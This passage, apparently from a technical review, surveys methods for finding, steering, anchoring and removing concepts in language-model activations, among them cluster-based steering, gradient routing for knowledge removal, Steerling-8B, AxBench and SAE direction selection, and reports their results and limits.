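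The last row of the table is a control in which Makarov used the same 32 clusters but weighted them almost equally for every token, ignoring their sizes. Every token then gets nearly the same shift, yet toxicity still fell by about 30%. On Gemma, the version that varies the shift by token was not significantly better than this control. On Granite it was clearly better, but the two versions differ in more than one setting. Much of the benefit may therefore come from finding a better single vector.

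The measured improvement also depends on the toxicity classifier. On Granite, it showed up with two other classifiers, but on Gemma it showed up with only one of them, and only at a strength of 3.

With the strong regularisation set in the CHaRS code, the 32-cluster version's text degenerated into repeated fragments at a steering strength of 3. Regularisation this strong makes the plan send every cluster towards nearly the same point, as in the example where both source clusters move to (5, 0). Moving all tokens towards one point probably erases differences that the model needs to produce coherent text.

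Makarov also tested whether the method still works after quantisation, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory. With 8-bit and 4-bit weights, the 32-cluster version still produced 29% to 46% less toxicity than the single vector on Gemma and 56% to 60% less on Granite. Using shifts computed from the original model in the 4-bit model did not significantly increase toxicity, so users may not need to repeat the clustering after compressing a model.

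### One direction for each input

*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) chooses one shift for each activation instead of blending several. It works on the attention heads where a linear probe best detects the concept. In each head, it groups examples with the concept into two to six clusters, groups examples without it into the same number, and pairs the clusters one to one.

CHaRS pairs clusters that are close together, whereas IDEEA uses the pairing whose shifts are most nearly parallel. In the two-cluster example, the sensible pairing gives opposite shifts, (0, 2) and (0, −2), and so does the crossed one, (10, −2) and (−10, 2), so IDEEA's rule scores them equally. The method suits concepts whose shifts vary moderately around a common direction, but the case for using several clusters is strongest when the shifts point in different directions.

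While the model runs, one version of IDEEA finds the cluster nearest to the current activation and uses that cluster's shift. Another, called min-perp, uses the shift with the smallest component perpendicular to the activation, to change the activation's direction as little as possible.

Wang and colleagues tested both versions of IDEEA on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A model can score well on truth by answering "I have no comment", so they multiplied the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. One or the other version of IDEEA scored best on four of the six models, and SEA scored best on the other two. Averaged over the six, min-perp improved on the unsteered model by 34.2%, compared with 17.4% for SEA and 16.2% for ITI, which adds a single vector at selected attention heads.

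Most of min-perp's lead over SEA comes from Gemma2 2B, where min-perp raised a very low score from 0.279 to 0.572 and SEA slightly reduced it. Without this model, the average improvement is about 20% for min-perp and 21% for SEA. SEA uses no clusters and applies the same matrices to every input, so editing a subspace of the current activation can work about as well as choosing between clusters.

The improvement over a single vector was also uneven in other tests, all on Llama3 8B. In a game where the model divides money between itself and a stranger, the nearest-cluster version raised four social traits by an average of 292%, compared with 269% for ITI and 272% for naming the trait in the prompt. It turned 46% of left-leaning statements into right-leaning ones, about the same as a single vector added to the residual stream, while min-perp turned 51%. On prompts designed to elicit toxic answers,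 85% of answers were safe with the nearest-cluster version, compared with 79% for ITI and 92% for a direction from a sparse autoencoder.

IDEEA scored lower on TruthfulQA when Wang and colleagues made it more flexible. They first dropped the fixed pairing of clusters and let each activation use the shift between its nearest cluster of each kind, which lowered the score in all six models, by 0.033 on average. Also letting the number of clusters vary between heads and between the two kinds of example lowered it by a further 0.041.

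## Giving concepts a fixed place during training

The methods described so far look for a concept in the activations of a trained network. Another approach is to choose the concept's place before training and use labelled examples to put it there. If this works, nobody has to estimate a direction afterwards, and deleting a few known weights should remove the concept permanently.

### Whitening and bottlenecks

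Two methods from 2020 did something similar. One is concept whitening, by Zhi Chen, Yijie Bei and Cynthia Rudin. It replaces batch normalisation, which rescales activations, with a transformation that aligns individual axes with chosen concepts, and it needs a set of example inputs for each concept. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) reports that concept whitening does this without hurting the network's performance.

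Concept bottleneck models, by Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, score a set of concepts and base every prediction on those scores alone. A network that identifies birds might score wing colour and beak shape, then use those scores to predict the species. The original method needs labels for every concept as well as for the final answer. As Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a score can also contain information beyond the concept it is named after. For example, a score for "sports" might carry information about gender, and the prediction would then depend on both.

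### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to control which parts of a network learn from which examples by changing the backward step of training. Ordinarily, the gradient of the loss flows backwards through the layers and adjusts all the weights that contributed to the output.

1. The user gives each training example a mask, which contains one number for each entry of certain activations. The numbers are usually 0 or 1.
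2. The network processes the example as usual, and the mask has no effect on its output.
3. When the gradient flows back, the method multiplies it by the mask, so a 0 blocks it.
4. The optimiser updates the weights using whatever gradient remains.

Suppose a layer has two output entries, with gradients of 0.3 and −0.2, and the example's mask is (0, 1). The mask changes the gradients to 0 and −0.2, so this example doesn't update the weights that produce the first entry, even though that entry contributed to the prediction.

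In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. It compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They used images of 0 to 4 to update only the weights behind the first 16 numbers, and images of 5 to 9 to update only those behind the last 16. A separate decoder, trained on the last 16 numbers alone, could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This is a stricter test of leakage than a linear probe because the decoder was itself a small neural network.

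They also trained a language model with 303 million parameters. Wherever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradient in layers 6 to 18 at every entry of the residual stream except the first. The first entry came to represent California, and adding a number to it steered the model towards text about California. The output vectors most similar to that entry's direction included those for "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not blocked gradients for those tokens.

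Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. They suggest that the routed examples build a feature in the chosen place, which then becomes active on related text too. Because the feature already improves predictions on that text, the network is less likely to learn it again elsewhere. Absorption helps when labels are incomplete, but it can also absorb concepts that the user wanted to keep separate, such as Oregon.

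### Deleting what training has gathered

To test concept removal, the same team added extra neurons to a language model with 28 million parameters and trained it on children's stories. In stories that mentioned forests or trees, they routed certain tokens to the new neurons. After training, they deleted these neurons and briefly retrained the model on other stories.

When the researchers labelled only some of the forest stories, deleting the extra neurons raised the model's loss on forest stories more than filtering the labelled ones out of training did. This is probably because the extra neurons had absorbed some of what the model learned from the unlabelled stories, which filtering leaves in the training data. However, deletion also made the model worse at other stories, more so when the researchers had routed more data. When they labelled every forest story, filtering made the model harder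 to retrain on the topic than deletion did.

In a larger test, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers of a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on a set of biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so deletion alone was not selective. They then repaired the model with 32 training steps on web text and tried to restore its performance on biology with two example texts. The loss remained 0.18 above its original level on biology, but only 0.03 above on web text.

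*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) develops this approach into selective gradient masking, which directs target knowledge into designated parameters. The paper tests it in an artificial two-language setting and by removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. In both tests, it achieved a better trade-off than data filtering or earlier forms of gradient routing between removing the target knowledge and keeping the rest. It tolerated labelling errors, and further training did not easily undo the removal, but it makes training less compute-efficient.

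The masks are much less effective when a model has already learned the material. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) studies mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of many parallel subnetworks, called experts. It adds new experts to a pretrained model, uses gradient masking to direct hazardous biology knowledge into them, and then deletes those experts. With masking alone, the remaining model still scored 68.4% on a test of that knowledge. Masking had stopped the original experts from learning more, but it had not removed the knowledge already stored in them. The full method therefore adds two mechanisms for moving existing knowledge into the new experts, and a clean-up step after the deletion.

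### Anchoring a concept to a direction

Gradient routing controls which weights learn from an example, but not how they represent it. Fraser and Wielopolski's method, Sparse Concept Anchoring, also controls which direction in latent space represents a concept.

They tested it on autoencoders for colours. The input is a colour's red, green and blue values, each between 0 and 1. The encoder turns these into a vector of four or five numbers and scales it to length 1, so activations differ only in direction. The decoder then reconstructs the colour from this vector.

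Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus several penalties. One penalty spreads the activations apart. For each pair of colours in a batch, it is the dot product of their activations raised to the 100th power. A dot product of 0.99 gives a penalty of 0.37, but 0.9 gives only about 0.00003, so the penalty affects only activations that nearly coincide or, because the power is even, are nearly opposite.

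Other penalties apply only to labelled examples. The anchor term is 1 − z·v, where z is the activation and v is the chosen direction. If z = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) and v = (1, 0, 0, 0), the penalty is 0.4, and it falls to 0 as z turns towards v. For a concept that needs several dimensions, the subspace term sums the squares of z's entries outside the chosen dimensions. For the same z, this term is 0 if the first two dimensions are chosen and 0.64 if only the first is.

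Reversing these terms pushes activations away from a direction or out of a dimension. The reversed terms need no labels because they apply to every example.

Each time pure red came up in training, it had an 8% chance of being labelled "red". The chance fell steeply for other colours, to 0.8% for an orange with half as much green as red. A typical run labelled about 83 of its 96,064 training examples, or 0.09%. But these examples were drawn repeatedly from a grid of only 512 colours, and the labelling formula implies that roughly 30 of those colours, or 6%, received the label at least once. The method works with few and noisy labels, but the 0.09% figure understates how much of the grid was labelled.

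Fraser and Wielopolski could not find fixed penalty weights that worked well, so they changed these weights during training. They tuned the schedules by hand as they watched the activations move.

### Two ways to remove red

They trained 60 autoencoders for each of two designs and removed red in two ways. Suppression projects out the red direction while the network runs. Deletion permanently zeroes the encoder weights that produce the first entry of the activation and the decoder weights that use it.

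Suppression leaves pure red with an activation close to zero, so the decoder's output depends almost entirely on its biases, the constants it adds whatever the input. If these produce middle grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), each of red's three colour values is wrong by 0.5, and the mean squared error is 0.25.

Deletion happens before the model rescales every activation to length 1. Suppose red's activation is (0.99, 0.1, 0.1, 0). Deleting the first entry leaves (0, 0.1, 0.1, 0), which rescaling turns into about (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0). This activation has length 1 and may belong to another colour. If the output is a random colour, with each value equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the expected mean squared error is 1/3.

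These figures, which the paper calls theoretical bounds, are expected errors under assumptions about the decoder. An output of cyan, for instance, would exceed them with an error of 1. The measured errors were slightly higher than expected, at 0.284 for suppression in the first design and 0.343 for deletion in the second. The table shows how much each edit increased the error, which was 0.00 for every colour before editing.

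| Colour | Attraction only, suppression | Attraction only, deletion | With repulsion, suppression | With repulsion, deletion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the first design, deletion damaged cyan as much as red. The anchor term had pulled red towards (1, 0, 0, 0), but nothing reserved that dimension for red. Cyan, red's opposite, settled near the other end of the same axis, so it also depended on the deleted entry. Suppression spared cyan because the version in the paper's appendix acts only on activations that point towards red. An ordinary projection would have removed cyan's component too.

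The second design pushed all examples out of the first dimension and away from the direction opposite red. This repulsion was strongest early in training, so it cleared the dimension before the anchor term pulled red into it. Deletion then left cyan intact. The second design also had an extra dimension and more layers, so repulsion may not explain the whole improvement.

The table shows the most selective of the best runs for each design. To measure selectivity, Fraser and Wielopolski calculated how well a colour's similarity to red predicted its error after the edit. On average, similarity explained 95% of the variation in error for suppression in the first design, with little difference between runs. For deletion in the second design, the average was 86%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, so some runs were much less selective than the one in the table.

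In another experiment, the method also worked for a concept that needs two dimensions. The researchers confined vivid colours to the first two dimensions, where the hues formed a colour wheel. Deleting both dimensions raised the error for red, lime, cyan and purple by 0.16 to 0.33, but did not change it for black, grey and white.

Deleting a concept may still leave traces of it. In the example above, red's activation has a length of only 0.14 before rescaling, so anyone who can inspect the encoder might identify the removed colour from its unusually short activations.

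These networks are tiny, with one or two hidden layers of 10 or 16 units on each side. Fraser and Wielopolski suggest testing the method next on models about the size of GPT-2. A transformer's residual stream might carry a concept around the anchored place, and similarity is much harder to define between texts than between colours.

### Steerling-8B

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs built concepts into a much larger model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion language model that learned to fill in masked tokens and writes text in blocks of 64.

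Its training used far more labels than the colour experiments did. The team had a language model tag 44 million passages and grouped the tags into about 33,600 concepts. They then trained a smaller model to predict these concepts, along with some labels for tone and other attributes, and used it to label 11 billion passages.

To check whether people would recognise the concepts, the team showed annotators the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. Annotators said the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and called them incoherent in 17%.

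The concepts enter the computation after the last layer. A module splits the final activation h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

To get k, the module estimates how strongly each named concept is present on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies each estimate by that concept's learned vector, and adds up the results. It calculates u in the same way for about 100,000 unnamed concepts. The remainder, ε, is whatever k and u don't capture. Because the map from h to the token scores is linear, each concept contributes separately to each score. If a concept has a strength of 0.9 and its vector has a dot product of 2 with a token's vector, the concept adds 1.8 to that token's score.

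The three parts always add up to h, however poor the concepts are, because ε is defined as the remainder. Training therefore has to make the concepts useful. The loss rewards correct predictions of the labels and penalises correlation between k and u. Training also drops ε at random so the model can't rely on it too much. In the early stages, it often replaces the predicted concepts with the labelled ones.

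After instruction tuning, the final stage of training, k and u together accounted for 89% of the total size of the contributions to the scores. This figure includes the unnamed concepts, so it does not measure how much the named ones explain. The measured dependence between the named and unnamed parts also rose during this stage, from 1.55 to 2.86.

Steerling-8B gives each concept its own vector, whose direction is learned during training rather than fixed in advance as in Sparse Concept Anchoring. Steerling-8B's module directly constrains only the final activation, so earlier layers may represent the same concept differently.

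### Teaching the model to respond to edits

To steer Steerling-8B towards a concept, Madsen and colleagues add the concept's vector to the activations from a chosen layer onwards. They tested this on 72 random concepts. The table gives another language model's average ratings for concept and quality, each out of 2, and their harmonic mean.

| Method and stage of training | Concept | Quality | Overall |
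|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompting, after pretraining | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Giving a concept its own vector did not always make it controllable. After pretraining, about a third of the less frequent concepts did not become active in the module at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the absence of such edits during training.

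They then trained the model to respond to concept vectors by adding them at tokens labelled with those concepts and rewarding the model for detecting the added concept and for predicting words typical of it. In a short controlled run, this training raised the overall steering score from 1.09 to 1.19 with little change in ability. But a model trained to respond to a vector may do so even if it doesn't rely on that vector when it writes about the concept unprompted. The ratings also don't measure side effects on other concepts.

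Suppressing a concept raises a problem like the one with cyan. Subtracting the vector for academic publishing makes publishing words less likely but also promotes unrelated words whose vectors point the opposite way, such as "breakpoints". Madsen and colleagues therefore also lower the scores of tokens whose vectors point the same way as the concept's and leave the others unchanged.

### The cost in ability

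Before instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged 57.8%. The gap was wider after instruction training, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and five comparable models averaged 45.4%. These gaps don't isolate the concepts' effect on the scores, because the models also differ in their data, training methods and amount of computation.

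Madsen and colleagues also trained series of smaller models with and without the concept module, and concluded that the module harms performance only slightly and that the harm does not grow with scale. The smallest models are a poor guide to this, because the module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only about 4% in Steerling-8B. The fitted curves imply that very large next-token models would reach a lower loss with concepts than without them (1.19 against 1.86). This is probably an artefact of how much the module handicaps the smallest models, which Madsen and colleagues acknowledge makes the curves steeper. Comparing Steerling-8B with a model of the same size, trained in the same way but without concepts, would measure the module's effect more directly.

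### Retrieving similar training texts

Steerling-8B's software can also retrieve training passages that resemble text the model has written. It averages the model's activations over that text and uses a small network to convert the average into the format of an index of 11 billion training passages, then returns the nearest matches.

Madsen and colleagues call this a "scalable proxy for influence" because it finds similar texts instead of estimating their effect on the model. Influence functions would take too much computation at this scale. The index also stores vectors from a different model, the one that labelled the passages, so the matches partly reflect which passages have similar vectors in that model. When the query was a passage already in the index, the search returned that passage among its top ten results 96.8% of the time. This test shows that the search is accurate, but it doesn't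 measure influence.

### Choosing concepts in advance

All these methods require someone to decide beforehand which concepts or texts matter. Fraser and Wielopolski argue that only a small fraction of the knowledge in a large model is critical to safety, so anchoring a handful of concepts might be enough. But developers can't choose concepts to address a behaviour that nobody expected.

A long list of concepts doesn't solve this problem if it comes from the topics of ordinary text. In Steerling-8B's library, 38% of the concepts fall under science, while only about 80 of the 33,732 labels describe tone and 8 concern alignment. The model's unnamed concepts can hold information that the library lacks, but someone has to work out what they represent after training, as with the directions of a sparse autoencoder.

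## Whether finding a concept shows how to change it

Many editing methods first locate a concept, often with a probe, and then intervene there. The assumption is that the best place to find a concept is also the best place to change it. Several studies have tested this by measuring how well both finding and changing work on the same facts or concepts.

### Locating facts and rewriting them

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, which changes a fact in a language model by altering one weight matrix in a multilayer perceptron (MLP). They chose the layer by causal tracing. For example, a model given "The Space Needle is in the city of" assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for the Space Needle lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original outputs of a few neighbouring MLPs at one token and records the fraction of the lost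 probability that returns, which is one half if the probability rises to 0.462. On average, this fraction was largest when the restored MLPs were in early-to-middle layers, so Meng and colleagues chose a layer in that range to edit.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this reasoning one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine layers and used ROME to insert a false answer at each of those layers in turn. They scored an edit by how far it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the maximum possible rise. An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5.

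The tracing effect hardly predicted how well an edit worked. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

The result is less decisive than these percentages suggest, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation to explain within most layers. But the result also held when Hase and colleagues used four editing methods on five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most when the task was to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject, which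 closely resembles causal tracing.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information accumulated at other layers. Many layers could store a given fact, even if only some of them do. Causal tracing is an intervention, so it does show that the model can use the restored activations. But a layer can carry a fact without being the best place to change it, so evidence that the model uses a layer doesn't establish that editing that layer will work.

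### Truthfulness at random attention heads

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) examined whether, conversely, a successful edit shows where a concept is located. They started from ITI, which adds its vectors at the attention heads where a probe best distinguishes true from false answers. In Alpaca-7B, adding vectors at the best 16 of 1,024 heads made answers more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looks like good evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

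The comparison with random heads is unfair if the method finds poor vectors for them. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. The trained edit at the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as one that could use every head, but so did trained edits at random heads. They then tried 24 randomly picked single heads and found five where an edit was just as effective. None of the five had high probe accuracy.

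Their edits were less local than this suggests. Each one writes to the residual stream through the selected heads, but its strength depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so an edit at a "single head" can draw on information from the others. The experiment still shows that edits can be trained to produce truthful answers from many places, much as gender can be read from more than one subspace of BERT. High probe accuracy didn't identify a place the model relies on more than others, so being able to read a concept somewhere doesn't show that the model uses it there. However, the chosen heads kept a small advantage when the researchers scored the probabilities of fixed answers instead of the text the model wrote.

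### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared detection and steering on a much larger scale. It took 500 concepts from published descriptions of sparse autoencoder (SAE) directions and tested each method at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training texts, half with the concept and half without it.

The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than a text without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For steering, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method pushes it towards the concept. Another language model gives each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any rating gives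 0. For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on five instructions and tested it on five others.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---:|---:|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE direction chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE direction chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
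| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |

The linear probe was almost the best method for detection but one of the worst for steering. For SAEs, using labelled texts to pick the direction that best detected each concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

One reason for the difference is that the best direction for reading a concept can be a poor one for changing it, as in the earlier four-point example. ReFT-r1 does well on both measures because it trains a single direction both to detect the concept and to produce text that expresses it.

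The detection test is also fairly easy. A classifier that used only word counts, not the model's activations, scored 0.914. In the training data, GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept and Gemma wrote those without it, so some directions may partly capture the difference between the two models' writing. A high detection score therefore doesn't show that the model uses the direction, or even that the direction represents only the named concept.

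Detecting concepts and steering towards them can conflict within a single method. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained small add-ons to steer Gemma-2-2B towards the same 500 concepts. Increasing one training setting tenfold raised the steering score from 0.851 to 0.867 but lowered the detection score from 0.607 to 0.571.

### Choosing SAE directions by their effects

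AxBench gave SAEs a poor reputation for steering, but Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that researchers had been choosing the wrong directions. Researchers usually describe a direction by the texts that activate it, but these may not match the text it makes the model produce.

Each direction gets an input score and an output score. Both use the 20 tokens that the direction would promote most if the model's final layer read it directly. The input score is the share of the direction's most strongly activating tokens that are among these 20. The output score measures how likely the highest-ranked of the 20 becomes when the direction is amplified while the model reads "In my experience,". One direction in Gemma-2-2B is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Steering with it had no useful effect and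 eventually made the model repeat "school". Another direction has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced coherent sentences about hair. Few directions scored highly on both measures. High input scores were most common in early layers and high output scores in late ones.

Arad and colleagues repeated the steering test on Gemma-2-9B, using only directions with an output score of at least 0.1. The steering scores were 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. Selection explains only part of this roughly threefold improvement. With all the directions included, the scores were already 0.293 and 0.387, perhaps because Arad and colleagues had sampled different instructions. The filter also drops every concept whose direction scores below 0.1, while the published scores for other methods cover all 500 concepts. The experiment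 shows that the output score identifies directions that steer well, but not that SAEs can steer towards any concept a user might want.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared whole SAEs instead of single directions. They trained 90 SAEs on three models and ranked them by how interpretable their directions were and by how well those directions steered the models. Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.298, so in a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one also steers better about 65% of the time. They then selected directions by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering by 52.5% over selection by output score, and the link between interpretability and steering disappeared. The improvement may be somewhat inflated, because they tried several groups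 of directions for each SAE and kept the group that steered best.

These results suggest that a readable direction is often not useful for steering, but the descriptions may be partly at fault. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the descriptions with tags people had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched a direction to a tag such as "baseball" if it was active on a large share of the words in posts with that tag but not in other posts. They kept the 50 best matches from each site.

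In Gemma-2-9B, steering with these directions worked about as well as the LoRA fine-tuning in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. Dropping the output-score test from the selection made little difference. So for these concepts, finding a direction from labelled texts was a good guide to how it would steer. The tags probably also describe easier concepts than the original descriptions do, since prompting worked better with them too. But easier concepts alone would not explain why SAEs nearly closed the gap with prompting in how well the answers expressed the concept.

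*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that adding more of the top-ranked directions did not consistently improve steering with any of the selection methods it tested. Beyond some number, the extra directions had little effect or counteracted the others.

### What prompting does differently

Prompting also changes a model's activations, so researchers can compare its effect with that of a steering vector. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, had models answer questions with an added instruction, such as one to be sycophantic. They then ran the same answers through each model without the instruction and calculated the difference in activations. Unlike a constant steering vector, the instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others.

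Heyman and Vandeputte's method keeps a single direction v but calculates a strength for each token. It adds α · max(0, w·x + b)v to the activation x, where w, b and v are trained to imitate the effect of the prompt. The method resembles CLAS, except that the strength can't become negative. They report that it outperformed earlier steering methods and compared well with prompting on AxBench. A direction that steers poorly at constant strength may therefore still be the right one.

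AxBench measures only two kinds of harm, loss of fluency and failure to follow the instruction. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, for many more kinds. They measured how strongly each method made the answers express the concept and how it affected fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and truthfulness. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, any activation-editing method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects overall.

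The version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method that edits every layer illustrates the trade-off. In Gemma-2-9B, it raised the concept rating by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, but its side effects averaged a loss of 0.12 on a normalised scale. The overall comparison of methods depends on how Yang and colleagues combine the side effects into one number, so a user who cares only about mathematics might rank the methods differently.

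Side effects generally increased with steering strength. When Yang and colleagues gave the instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, the models often still expressed the concept, but the side effects grew, especially in fluency and in how well answers addressed the instruction. An experimenter who checked only for the target concept would have missed this. The vectors clearly affect the model's behaviour, but they don't change the target concept on its own. Ong and colleagues' results suggest that checking the angles between directions wouldn't have predicted most of these side effects.

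### Edits outside the natural range

Steering and swaps can also mislead when they produce activations that no real input would. Grant and colleagues proved that swapping entries between natural activations will eventually do this unless the natural region is a box aligned with the axes. For example, if natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first entry from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. They also found in practice that activations shifted away from the natural ones when they added a difference in means, rebuilt activations with an SAE or used Boundless DAS.

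They consider a shift harmless if later layers ignore it, as with the disconnected entry in the earlier two-entry example. A shift can also be harmless if later layers respond only to the sign of a value and the edit doesn't change the sign. Whether a shift matters depends on the claim the researcher wants to support, because a change that doesn't affect the final answer may still mislead someone studying the layers in between.

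Other shifts activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways. In their example network, class A has the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The mean of A minus the mean of B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). One unit in the next layer computes x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ and outputs zero if the result is negative, so it outputs zero for all four activations. Adding the difference in means to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit now outputs 0.5. This output alone switches the answer from B to A. The edit gives the expected answer, but through a unit that no natural input activates. The dormant pathway in GPT-2 Small is a similar case.

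A shift can also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the same edit gives class A in most contexts but an unrelated class C in a few, although the unedited network would not choose C there. Researchers can't test every context, so they can't rule out such effects by experiment alone.

To keep edits closer to natural activations, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training loss of distributed alignment search (DAS). For example, if a swap should produce an activation for a red square, the term penalises the distance and the angle between the edited activation and the average of natural activations for red squares. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this term a small weight brought edited activations closer to natural ones without reducing swap accuracy.

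They then used a version of this loss on its own, in a small network trained on artificial data with ten classes. They measured the average distance the edited activations would have to move to match the natural ones. It was 0.032 with the usual DAS loss and 0.007 with theirs, which also gave slightly higher accuracy (99.9% against 99.7%). Their version also worked better when they learned the subspace on some classes and tested it on others. Across these tests, the distance explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes.

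The evidence that smaller shifts generalise better comes only from artificial data. Grant and colleagues also warn that a small shift can still activate a hidden pathway. Even a successful intervention may therefore not show that the network normally uses a concept that can be read from its activations, because it may reveal only what the network can do with an unnatural activation.

### Why the same vector works on some prompts and not others

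Steering results also vary between prompts, even with the same vector and strength. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain this by comparing the steering vector with the change that each prompt needs. They find that change by adding a request for the concept to the prompt and subtracting the original prompt's activation from the new one. This difference defines the prompt's axis. An ordinary steering vector is an average over many examples, so for any one prompt it has a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it.

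Their account assumes that several overlapping concepts contribute to the needed change. Suppose the target concept contributes (3, 1) and the others together contribute (2, −1). The vertical parts cancel, so the sum is (5, 0) and the axis is horizontal. A steering vector that leans upwards favours the target concept, and one that leans downwards favours the others. But contributions of (3, −1) and (2, 1) would give the same axis and reverse the effect, so knowing the axis isn't enough to tell which way a steering vector should lean.

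In a real model, the perpendicular part can point in thousands of directions. Gao and colleagues keep the two most important, which form a plane, and call the parts of this plane that favour the target concept "sensitive sectors". The cylinder is named for the axis and this plane.

They looked for these sectors by optimising vectors to make the model produce a particular sentence and then varying the perpendicular part. In the examples they show, the favourable and unfavourable regions stayed in roughly the same places as the position along the axis changed. This is the most direct evidence for the account, although it comes from individual prompts and vectors fitted to them.

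They also tested ordinary steering vectors for 100 concepts in Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B, gradually removing the perpendicular part. When they kept more of it, the concept appeared at a lower steering strength, but the text also became incoherent at a lower strength. The account predicts both effects, but so does a simpler explanation: removing the perpendicular part shortens the steering vector, and a shorter vector has less effect of any kind. If the vector is at 60° to the axis, removing that part halves its length. Comparing vectors of equal length would distinguish the two explanations.

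Finally, Gao and colleagues compared pairs of prompts for the same concept. If the axis determined the sensitive sectors, prompts with similar axes should start to express the concept at similar steering strengths. The correlation was −0.034, not significantly different from zero. This fits their claim that the sectors can't be inferred from the axis, though noise in measuring when a concept first appears would also weaken the correlation.

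If the account is right, a direction's effect depends on what else the prompt contains, so even a direction that the model uses won't give reliable control over a concept. Knowing the axis would help only a little, because computing it for a new prompt requires first asking the model for the concept in words, and on AxBench asking in words already works better than most steering.
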